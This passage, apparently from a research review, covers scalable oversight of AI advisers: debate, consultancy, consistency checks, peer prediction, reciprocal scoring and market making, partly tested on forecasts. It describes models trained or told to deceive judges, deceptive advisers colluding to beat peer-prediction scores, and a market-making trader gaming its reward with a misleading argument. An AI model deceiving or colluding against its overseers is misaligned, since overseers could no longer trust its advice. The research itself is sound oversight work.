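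Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, adds an opponent who can point such things out. A debater who expects the opponent to expose a lie in a way the judge can follow has no incentive to lie. In the version used by Michael and colleagues, the judge first gives a probability for each answer. The judge and the two debaters then take turns until the judge ends the debate. The debaters can see the judge's probabilities throughout, and each debater's score depends on the final probability the judge gives the answer they defended.

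Debate can beat random consultancy simply because its judges always hear someone defend the right answer, while judges in random consultancy hear this only half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore also had their judges answer without any adviser.

Debate has an advantage in the story experiments because a debater can quote a passage the judge has not read. Debaters arguing about a forecast have no such text. They can prove that a bill has passed one chamber of a parliament, but the judge must still estimate its chances in the other. Two studies from 2026 are closer to forecasting because the debaters had no hidden text to quote, although the researchers knew the right answers.

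In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technical subjects unfamiliar to most people, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the subject. Each judge chose between two statements, then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single consultant, and chose again. The share of people who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a consultant.

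This is weaker evidence for favoring debate over consultancy than it appears. The percentages are consistent with about 92 judges in the debates and 80 in the consultancies. With groups of that size, the final difference of 8.9 points has a standard error of about 7.6 points. The debate group also started below 50%, so its accuracy would have tended to rise even if some of its judges had guessed again at random.

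Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that may be due to chance. Both models were far more accurate than the human judges before the debate, so it had less room to raise their accuracy and more room to lower it. Carro and colleagues take the mixed results as a warning against replacing human judges with weaker models.

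*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a form of debate with no assigned sides. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five combinations of models, on a 100-point measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The judge improved mainly by accepting fewer wrong solutions, which matters in training because accepting a wrong solution rewards the model for a mistake.

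In the other two combinations, the critic made no significant difference. It was no better than the judge at recognising errors, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it classifies solutions better than the judge and the judge verifies its claims, though they acknowledge that five combinations are too few to establish a rule. The second condition is harder to meet with forecasts, because a judge can run a program to see whether it fails but can check only the facts behind a prediction.

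### What an adviser gains by arguing for the truth

All these studies measure how often the judge is right. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, think this is the wrong measure for a method meant to keep AI systems honest. They imagine a judge who believes whatever the adviser says. If the adviser tells the truth 90% of the time, the judge will be right 90% of the time without overseeing anything. If the adviser started lying, the judge would believe the lies.

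They propose measuring the agent score difference, which is how much more an adviser gains by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood:

$$\text{ASD}=\log p_{\text{true}}-\log p_{\text{false}}$$

Here $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after an adviser argues for it, and $p_{\text{false}}$ is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after an adviser argues for that instead. The two need not add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations. If the judge gives a truthful adviser's answer 80% and a lying adviser's answer 60%, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. For the judge who believes everything, both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero.

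The measure also allows a fair comparison with having no adviser. Even a judge who ignores all advice rewards the truth to some extent, because the judge is often right and an adviser scores better by defending what the judge already believes. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues compared these methods on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the only judge model. Debate had the largest agent score difference, and consultancy had a smaller one than using no adviser. The researchers suspect that conversation gives a consultant more opportunity to manipulate the judge.

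The quiz by Schoenegger and colleagues gives a similar result if we use the shares of people who chose each answer in place of one judge's probabilities. Without advice, 70.2% chose the right answer and 29.8% the wrong one, a difference of 0.86 between the natural logarithms of the two shares. The difference was 0.73 with human persuaders and 0.61 with Claude, so the conversations reduced the advantage of arguing for the truth, at least on this logarithmic scale. The advantage was about 40 percentage points with no adviser or a human one, and 38 with Claude.

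To measure the agent score difference, researchers tell one adviser to defend the truth and another to defend a falsehood, so they need to know which answer is true. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that methods may do well in such tests only because the questions have known answers. Open forecasts could test this, but the measure is harder to use when the answer is not yet known.

### When neither side is the truth

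Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening. A judge starts at 50%, and an adviser who argues that it will happen moves the judge to 70%. The judge was 10 points too low and is now 10 points too high, so the expected Brier score is the same before and after:

$$(0.5-0.6)^2+0.6\times0.4=0.25$$
$$(0.7-0.6)^2+0.6\times0.4=0.25$$

The actual scores will still make the adviser look helpful or harmful depending on the outcome, even though the adviser's argument was equally good either way. The judge's score improves from 0.25 to 0.09 if the event happens and worsens to 0.49 if it doesn't.

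The same problem affects any comparison between advisers who turned out to be right and advisers who turned out to be wrong. Let $p$ be the probability of the likelier outcome. Suppose that judges give an adviser's side a probability $a$ when the adviser defends the likelier outcome, and $b$ when the adviser defends the other one. With probability $p$ the likelier outcome happens, and the agent score difference is $\log a-\log b$. Otherwise the outcome makes the second adviser the truthful one, and the difference is $\log b-\log a$. On average,

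$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASD}]=(2p-1)(\log a-\log b)$$

With $a=0.8$ and $b=0.6$, the difference would be 0.29 on a question with a known answer. On an event with a 60% chance, it averages 0.06, a fifth as much, so detecting it takes at least 25 times as many questions. When the likelier outcome has a 90% chance, the effect shrinks by only a fifth, and about 1.6 times as many questions may be enough. The 56% in the quiz is the same factor, since $2\times14/18-1=0.56$.

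The best questions for testing whether a judge rewards good arguments are ones that a well-informed adviser can answer with near certainty but the judge has little idea about. A question on which everyone's estimate is close to 50% provides almost no information about the judge.

Another measure doesn't depend on how predictable the events are. Imagine a gullible judge who always moves $s$ towards whichever side the adviser defends. If a coin toss chooses the side, the judge's expected Brier score becomes worse by

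$$\frac{(g+s-p)^2+(g-s-p)^2}{2}-(g-p)^2=s^2$$

where $g$ is the judge's first probability and $p$ is now the probability that the event happens. A judge who always moves by 20 points loses 0.04 on average, whatever the value of $p$. To gain from random consultancy, a judge has to respond more to good arguments than to bad ones. An ideal judge would end up near 60% in the example whichever side the adviser defended, because a weak case for one outcome is evidence for the other.

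### Running the protocols on open questions

A consultancy on an open question can follow the four steps set out earlier for delayed-resolution questions, with a coin toss to choose the adviser's side. Different judges should hear the case for each side of every question, so that researchers can compare the two once the answer is known. In a debate, both sides have a defender, so the coin toss only decides which model takes which side. The speaking order should also be random, or both debaters should write at the same time, since a judge may favour whoever speaks last.

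Michael and colleagues showed everyone the right answer as soon as a debate ended. Judges of forecasts would have to wait for the answer, so they couldn't learn from their mistakes during the experiment. Researchers could still reward debaters immediately based on the judge's final probability, but they would be rewarding persuasiveness before anyone knew who was right.

Researchers also need to distinguish honest advice from correct advice. They could ask the adviser for its own probability before the coin toss. An adviser that privately gives an event a 90% probability is arguing honestly if it defends "yes", even if the event doesn't happen. Researchers can check immediately whether judges respond more to honest arguments than to dishonest ones. Later, they can use the outcomes to check whether the adviser's private probabilities were accurate, since it could lie about those too.

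If an adviser's private estimate is 60%, arguing for either "yes" or "no" would overstate its confidence. It could instead argue for a number, with a coin toss deciding whether it defends its own 60% or an altered figure, such as 80%. If 60% is correct, the altered figure will have the better Brier score whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time. But its score will be worse by a larger margin when the event doesn't happen, so on average it will be worse by 0.04. Researchers would need about 190 independent outcomes from questions like this one to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

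The critic in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues could also be adapted to forecasts. One model would give a probability and its reasons, and another would say whether the probability was too high, too low or about right. A short exchange might be enough, since further rounds of argument after the critic's first statement made no measurable difference in their experiments. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has two expert models work through their disagreement together before a weaker judge decides. In forecasting, both models could settle on a probability such as 60%, but the judge would get no warning if they shared a mistake.

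No one seems to have published an experiment in which assigned sides debated still-open forecasts before a separate judge. The quiz by Schoenegger and colleagues comes closest, but it was a consultancy, with no opposing side. *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks* (2022) sets out formal rules for debates about future events, in which participants with better Brier scores have more influence on the group's forecast. Under these rules, nobody is assigned to defend a falsehood.

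Other work uses argument to improve an AI's own forecasts. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), language models reviewed one another's forecasts on 202 Metaculus questions that had already resolved. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes a prompt for a single model to imagine a three-turn debate and then give a probability. Under one prompt in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026), a model argues for a high probability and then attacks its own case. None of these methods includes a less informed judge whom a dishonest debater could mislead, so better forecasts would not show whether debate protects an overseer.

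## Scoring forecasts before the outcome is known

Some immediate scores aim closer to accuracy than a debate judge's final probability does. They measure whether a forecaster's answers contradict each other, how well the answers match or predict other people's, or how far an argument moves a forecast. Each of these is a proxy score, meaning a score that is available before the resolution and stands in for the outcome. (Early signs of a distant event can also stand in for it, but somebody still has to wait for them.)

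A good proxy score would let researchers develop oversight methods with much less waiting, and it would also work on questions that never resolve. It is useful only if forecasters who score well on it also tend to be right, and researchers can check this only on questions whose outcomes are known.

### Looking for contradictions

A person may be unable to tell whether a forecast is right but still notice that two forecasts can't both be right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed using such contradictions to test models that outperform people. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give the team at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If the model's forecasts break such a rule, at least one of them is wrong, but the check can't show which.

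Fluri and colleagues tried the idea on chess, where programs already beat every human. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling doesn't change who is winning. But when they did this to 200,000 such positions, Leela Chess Zero's evaluation, on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), changed by more than 0.05 in 20% of them and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In a position from a master-level game, the program gave Black a 68% chance of winning, then 0% after Black played the move it had recommended. A beginner could see that at least one of these estimates was wrong.

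The usual measure of inconsistency in forecasts is how much money a trader could make from it. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening, and agrees to trade at those prices. The trader sells the forecaster one contract for 60 cents that pays $1 if the event happens, and another for 50 cents that pays $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one contract will pay out, so the trader collects $1.10 and pays back $1, and the forecaster loses $0.10 whether or not the event happens.

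Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use a version of this measure in which prices move as the trader trades, so the guaranteed profit is smaller. For an event with a stated probability $a$ and its opposite with $b$, it is

$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)}+\sqrt{(1-a)b}\right)$$

The measure gives a score of about 0.01 for forecasts of 60% and 50%, whose sum misses 100% by ten points. Forecasts of 89% and 1% miss by the same amount but score 0.057, because the measure gives more weight to contradictions near certainty.

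The researchers tested language models from 2024 against ten logical rules, using questions from forecasting platforms and questions an AI had written from news articles. All the events came after the models' training data ended. Once the outcomes were known, the researchers compared each model's inconsistency with its Brier score. A positive correlation in the table means more consistent models were more accurate.

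| Rule (A, B and C are events) | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| A and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of A get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| If A implies B, then A is no likelier than B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| P(A and B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A or B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
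| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule for A, B and C | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| P(A) is the weighted average of P(A if B) and P(A if not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten rules | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Some of this correlation exists because better models are better at most things. The same models' error rates on MMLU's university-level exam questions correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the figures for all ten rules. A second measure of inconsistency, based on a statistical test, correlated more strongly with the Brier scores, at 0.85 and 0.66.

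A forecaster can also easily be consistent without knowing anything. Someone who gives 50% to every event and to its opposite offers a trader no profit on the pair, and obeys seven of the ten rules. They break the rule about "B but not A" and the two that multiply probabilities. These three rules had the highest correlations with accuracy on the news questions. This may be a coincidence, but it suggests that a rule is more informative when an ignorant forecaster can't easily satisfy it.

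Adding more rules won't solve the problem completely. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) point out in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that a forecaster who is certain of one precise outcome is perfectly consistent, however absurd that outcome is. They asked 15 models for the chances that a share's next-day return would fall in various ranges, then calculated the largest profit a trader could guarantee per dollar staked, which would be 0.05 in the example of 60% and 50%. The profits ranged from 0.002 to 0.199, and the models' rankings by profit and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91.

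Profits differed significantly in 101 of the 105 possible pairs of models, and Brier scores in only 32. The main advantage of a proxy score is that it can distinguish models more clearly, since luck in how events turn out doesn't affect it. But a clear difference in consistency doesn't establish a difference in accuracy. Several of the models may also have had training data from after the test period, which could have improved their Brier scores. Consistency also depended heavily on the prompt. When Andrews and Sarkar gave one model the company's name and a recent headline about it, its forecasts became less consistent, although extra information should help a forecaster.

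### Making forecasts consistent

Removing a contradiction between forecasts can guarantee a better total score, but not a better score on each question. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that an event will happen and a 50% chance that it won't. Changing these to 55% and 45% lowers the sum of the two Brier scores by 0.005 whatever happens, and lower is better. If the event happens, the sum falls from 0.16 + 0.25 to 0.2025 + 0.2025. But the score on the first question worsens from 0.16 to 0.2025, so someone who cares only about that question may lose by making the forecasts consistent.

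In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on 1,587 ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026. They wrote related questions for each one, such as its opposite. They had GPT-5.1 forecast all the questions separately with web search, then tried to reconcile the answers.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in contradictions among opposites and alternatives |
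|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Ask a language model without special training to reconcile them | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average ten separate forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Use a language model trained on past outcomes to reconcile them | −9.3% | −86% |

Of these four methods, the two that removed every contradiction were the least accurate, and one of them made the forecasts worse. A researcher who relied on consistency scores would have preferred those two. The trained model also read GPT-5.1's reasoning on each question, and without that reasoning the improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. The reasoning probably helped the model tell which of two conflicting forecasts was better, which a consistency check can't do.

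Other attempts have had similar results. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy one or two of their rules. This made the forecasts more consistent on those rules, but did not reliably improve their consistency on other rules or their accuracy. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) reports that reconciling a model's answers about factual statements and their opposites raised accuracy from 52.7% to 61.2%, but forcing its answers to agree across two wordings of a statement lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 46.8%.

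*Martingale Score* (He and Shirado, 2025) tests whether forecasts are consistent over time. Forecasters who expect to be more confident tomorrow should already be more confident today, so a rational forecaster's first probability can't predict which way it will move. If forecasts that start high tend to rise after more reasoning, and those that start low tend to fall, the reasoning is probably just entrenching the first guess. He and Shirado measure this pattern with a regression and report that their score predicts accuracy in fields with known answers. Researchers could apply it to overseers' probabilities before and after advice, but overseers who never change their minds or who ignore the adviser would not show the pattern.

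### Predicting other people's answers

Imagine a circle of radius 1 that rolls once around a circle of radius 3. Most people say that it turns three times, but the right answer is four. Slides by Qiu and colleagues use this puzzle to show how a layperson might identify an expert. Somebody who knows that the answer is four can guess that most others will say three, whereas people who say three are unlikely to expect anyone to say four. The layperson can therefore look for the people who predict others well and are hard to predict themselves. (The examiners who set this question in the 1982 SAT, an American university entrance exam, got it wrong.)

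Economists have developed this idea into peer prediction, a family of methods that score answers by how well they help to predict other answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models, with a small model as the overseer. The overseer first estimates how likely adviser B is to give the answer that B gave. It then reads adviser A's answer to the same question and estimates again. A's score is

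$$\ln \Pr(\text{B's answer, given A's})-\ln \Pr(\text{B's answer})$$

A scores 0.69 if its answer raises the overseer's estimate from 20% to 40%, and −0.69 if its answer misleads the overseer into lowering the estimate from 20% to 10%. The researchers repeat this for every pair of advisers and average the results.

Training a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers lowered its accuracy. Retraining it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the overseer had only 135 million parameters. Rewarding answers based on direct grades from a 7-billion-parameter model worked less well.

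The method also distinguished honest from deceptive answers when the advisers were more than 100 times larger than the overseer. Direct grading did worse than guessing when the advisers were only 5 to 20 times larger. Qiu and colleagues think that a wide capability gap helps because a weak overseer has to rely more on the answers it reads, so a misleading answer makes its predictions worse and gets a lower score.

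Their detailed results are less consistent. In one test, they compared the scores with whether individual answers were correct. The correlation was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter overseer and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Direct grading by a 7-billion-parameter model had the highest correlation in that comparison, 0.24. In another test, an honest copy of a model outscored a deceptive copy on 80% of questions with one overseer and on 44% with a larger one. They recommend choosing an overseer by testing several on tasks with known answers, so the method still needs some known answers.

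In theory, advisers do best by answering honestly if the others are honest too and everyone starts with the same beliefs about how the answers are related. Qiu and colleagues prove that a large and varied group can partly make up for differences in those beliefs. The proofs don't cover advisers who deceive together. In one experiment with four advisers, the deceptive ones outscored the honest ones once they made up half the group. Deception worked less well against a much smaller overseer, but the results were mixed when three of the four advisers were deceptive. In slides, Qiu suggests large and varied groups as a defence against collusion too, but acknowledges that this is more of a rule of thumb than a solution.

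An honest answer can still be wrong. If physicists in 1880 had scored one another this way, those who honestly reported believing in the aether would have scored well.

### Forecasting the forecasters

Reciprocal scoring is a simpler method for numerical forecasts. Organisers divide skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate, and pay each forecaster for coming close to the other group's median forecast. If you expect the other group to work hard and report what they find, your best strategy is to do the same.

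*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested this on questions that did resolve. In early June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. The researchers offered one group prizes for accuracy and another group prizes for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A third group could win prizes only by lottery. The table shows errors relative to the lottery group's average, in standard deviations, so lower numbers are better.

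| Forecasters | Median error | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes by lottery | −0.34 | 0.00 |
| Prizes for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.18 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.12 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.83 |

The two groups with incentives had almost the same median error, but this doesn't prove that the incentives work equally well. The difference between the two groups has a standard error of about 0.07, which is more than a third of their advantage over the lottery group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the group with prizes for accuracy did significantly better (p = 0.03). Ten questions are also too few to show that the result would hold for other subjects.

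Scoring people against a good crowd can even identify skill faster than scoring them against outcomes, as *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* found in a study of 894 people. The reason is that a single outcome is mostly luck. Compare a forecaster who knows the true probability $p$ with one who is off by $e$, and score both by their squared distance from a crowd that is off by $u$. The second forecaster's score is worse by

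$$(e-u)^2-u^2=e^2-2eu$$

If $e$ is 0.1 and $u$ is typically 0.05 in an unrelated direction, the difference has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so the mean equals two standard errors after four questions. In the earlier calculation, scoring the same two forecasters against outcomes instead of a crowd required 267 questions.

The formula also shows that this method can fail if the second forecaster makes exactly the crowd's mistake. Then $u$ equals $e$ and the difference becomes $-e^2$, so the mistaken forecaster scores better than the one who knows the truth. More questions would only make researchers more confident in the wrong ranking. This is a serious risk with AI advisers because they often learn from similar data and so can make the same mistakes, as CASP's structure predictors did when most of them used AlphaFold.

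Reciprocal scoring also discourages forecasters from using what only they know. Someone who has read an important article in an obscure language might believe that an event is 90% likely but expect the other group to say 60%, and would then score best by reporting 60%. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, there is only a 0.5% chance that nobody does. Large teams won't help if the forecaster is an AI that understands something nobody in the other group can, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant for.

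In August 2020, the same researchers used reciprocal scoring for questions whose answers can't be checked, such as how many American lives a national mask mandate would save. Two teams of proven forecasters ranked 13 policies or sets of policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. But agreement between teams can't show that the ranking was right. The forecasters also predicted total COVID-19 deaths, which could be checked later, and their median forecasts were too low for both years. They predicted 280,000 deaths for 2020, and the United States reported almost 379,000. They predicted about 110,000 for 2021, and the country had passed 300,000 by the end of September.

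### Rewarding arguments that move a forecast

Peer prediction and reciprocal scoring give scores to answers. Evan Hubinger proposed a score for arguments in *AI safety via market making* (2020). It involves two models and a person:

1. The first model predicts what probability the person will give to a statement after hearing all the arguments.
2. The second model writes an argument meant to change that prediction as much as possible.
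3. The first model reads the argument and predicts again. The two continue until the prediction stops changing.
4. The person reads the arguments and gives a probability, and training rewards the first model for having predicted it accurately.

The first model resembles a market maker who sets a price, and the second resembles a trader who profits by moving it. A one-sided argument earns the second model little reward if the first already expects the counterargument. After training, developers would keep the first model and discard the second.

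The second model must maximize only the reward for its next argument. If its reward is the size of each change, moving the prediction from 40% to 70% earns 30 points. A model that planned ahead could first lower the prediction to 10% with a misleading argument and then raise it to 70% by correcting the lie, for a total of 90 points. Another problem is that the predictor forecasts what the person will end up believing, which may be false. In a comment on the proposal, Rohin Shah added that the person has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments, whereas a judge in a debate only has to decide which side argued better. Establishing the sum of 1,000 numbers by adding two at a time might take about ten steps in a debate and about 1,000 in market making.

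If the first model predicts an event instead of a person's opinion, it can be corrected using actual outcomes. An adviser could then earn a reward today for changing a forecast that resolves next year, much as markets fund an idea before anyone knows whether it works.

Later outcomes would show whether the adviser deserved its influence on the forecasts. Suppose an argument moves a forecast from $g$ to $g'$. If $g'$ is the right probability, the expected Brier score improves by $(g'-g)^2$, or 0.09 for a move from 40% to 70%. If $g$ was right, the expected score gets worse by the same amount. Researchers could divide the average improvement in Brier scores by the average squared move. A ratio near 1 would mean that the forecasts typically moved about as far as they should have. A ratio near 0 would mean that they typically moved about twice as far as they should have.

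There seems to be no published test of this proposal on forecasts. *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tests a simplified version on factual and ethical questions with known answers. One copy of a model gave a probability, another argued against it, and they repeated this up to ten times. On each test, the Qwen models' accuracy rose by an average of 6 to 10 percentage points. The GPT and Llama models gained between 1 and 5 points on most tests and lost about 1 on a test about justice. Some of the improvement may come from answering more than once rather than from the opposing arguments, because Gho and colleagues compared each model's final answer with its first one. They trained neither copy, and the experiment did not involve a person's final opinion. An earlier trial, Holmes's *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, also left out the training,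 and Holmes describes it as too limited to evaluate the proposal.

### Checking a proxy score against outcomes

Researchers could use a proxy score to revise an oversight method daily, as they could with next-day questions, and then compare only the first and last versions on slower live questions. If the last version's Brier score is no better than the first's, they will have learned, before anyone uses the proxy on questions without outcomes, that it was misleading.

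Comparing different models is a weaker check, partly because general ability affects both scores. Such comparisons also tend to include few models, and with a dozen forecasters, a measured correlation of 0.62 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. Developers would use the score to choose between versions of an adviser, so comparing many versions of one adviser would be closer to that use.

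Researchers also need to repeat the check after training a model on the proxy score. An adviser that was consistent before training may have understood the subject, but training may teach it to give consistent answers without understanding any more. The check should include advisers instructed to deceive, some of them working together, because a score that works with honest advisers can favour dishonest ones once there are enough of them.

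A successful test of a scoring method applies mainly to similar questions. When Qiu and colleagues compared average peer-prediction scores with accuracy by subject, the correlation was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. In general knowledge, the method tended to give less accurate models higher scores, which a test on mathematics alone would not have revealed.

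## Questions that take years to resolve or are settled by later judgment

Proxy scores would be most useful for questions about the distant future, but those are the questions with the fewest outcomes to check the scores against. An adviser might recommend a pandemic or nuclear weapons policy whose results take decades to appear. Researchers who can't wait that long can look for early signs of the outcome or settle the question by careful human judgment.

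### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some questions would resolve within two years and others not until 2100. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants went through four stages and had incentives to be accurate and to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. In effect, each participant advised the others and had to decide whether to believe the advice they received.

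The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives these median estimates:

| By 2100 | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |

The two groups disagreed most about AI. Participants could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds during the tournament, even among the most active.

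Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this would be puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence rationally. They think participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and that this became easier as the risk of an embarrassing outcome moved further away. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated other people's long-run forecasts.

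Participants who commented on the announcement gave more ordinary explanations for why the tournament hadn't changed more minds. One usually waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by then. Another doubted that written comment threads suited such complicated subjects. A third noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Live conversations might have changed more minds, so the tournament is weak evidence about how much argument can shift people's views on questions about the distant future.

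The wording of a question can also change estimates of tiny risks far more than any argument did. In a separate survey, members of the public estimated the risk of extinction to be about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. One of the institute's employees expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who had more experience with the subject or with probabilities. An oversight experiment on such risks should ask for estimates in the same format before and after the advice.

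### What the first outcomes show

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups expected too much progress in climate technology and too little in AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems.

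| Outcome | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not significant. If one group had been advising the other, the capability gap would have been close to zero. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters couldn't beat simple programs that predicted no change or extended the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was still no sign that it beat trend extrapolation.

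The correlations between people's short-run accuracy and their various long-run risk estimates for 2100 were all close to zero, and none was significant. With at most 169 people, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.08 or more. Luck on the 38 questions also makes the accuracy scores noisy, which pulls any correlation towards zero. A weak relationship could therefore exist, but a strong one would probably have been visible.

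The AI questions seem to favour the experts. They gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so a reader who initially trusted both groups equally should now favour the experts by 3.7 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions gives about 65 to 1, but this treats the questions as independent. All four outcomes probably had the same main cause, faster AI progress than either group expected, so together they may provide little more evidence than one would. The questions also concern how quickly AI improves, and someone can expect rapid progress without expecting it to kill anyone.

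Even waiting until 2100 would hardly settle the disagreement about extinction, because people could score the forecasts only if humanity survived. The superforecasters gave survival a 99% chance and the experts gave it 94%. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.05, so survival would be almost no evidence for either group over the other.

### Who was most wrong about AI

More recent forecasts also underestimated AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd estimates that events these leaders expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

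Todd, like most forecasters, underestimated how fast AI would improve. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had been unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, so he often chose a number halfway between that trend and the slower one before it. He says his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected this at the end of 2025. He could make that correction because he got feedback quickly, which someone forecasting only 2050 would not have had.

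AI researchers were not always better than superforecasters. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd notes that OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, in September 2026. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters still put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem that year at 5%. These forecasters missed an event only a few months away, so long horizons don't fully explain the error.

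Forecasters did better on the economy, where most correctly expected no large effects on employment or output by now. Todd's list is also weaker evidence than its length suggests because its items, like the tournament's four AI questions, are not independent. Benchmark scores, company revenue and mathematical discoveries all depend on how fast AI improves. If progress had slowed in 2025, many of the same forecasters would have looked too optimistic on most of them at once.

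### Past accuracy as an early sign

When someone's long-range forecasts can't be scored yet, the obvious substitute is their record on short-range ones. That record is useful to the extent that short-range and long-range forecasting skill are correlated.

Suppose skill on one-year questions and skill on ten-year questions have a correlation of 0.3. If both are measured in standard deviations and follow a bell curve, then

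$$\text{expected ten-year skill}=0.3\times\text{one-year skill}$$

Someone one standard deviation above average on one-year questions should be only 0.3 standard deviations above average on ten-year questions. The best tenth of forecasters on one-year questions average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and should average about 0.5 above it on ten-year questions. Of two people chosen at random, the one with more short-range skill will be the better long-range forecaster about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

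Real tests do worse because they measure short-range skill imperfectly. If half of the variation in people's one-year scores is luck, a score one standard deviation above average predicts ten-year skill only about 0.2 standard deviations above average. Asking more one-year questions would reduce the luck, but it can't raise that prediction above 0.3. Nobody can measure the correlation between one-year and ten-year skill until the ten-year questions resolve, and it may be different for the next decade's problems.

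A good forecasting record in one subject may also fail to carry over to another. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, gives the example of *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario from 2021. Its predictions about AI technology mostly came true, while most of those about politics and culture did not. Nardo expects politics and the economy to matter more to the future of AI from now on, which would make records based on technical predictions less useful.

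### Indicators and conditional questions

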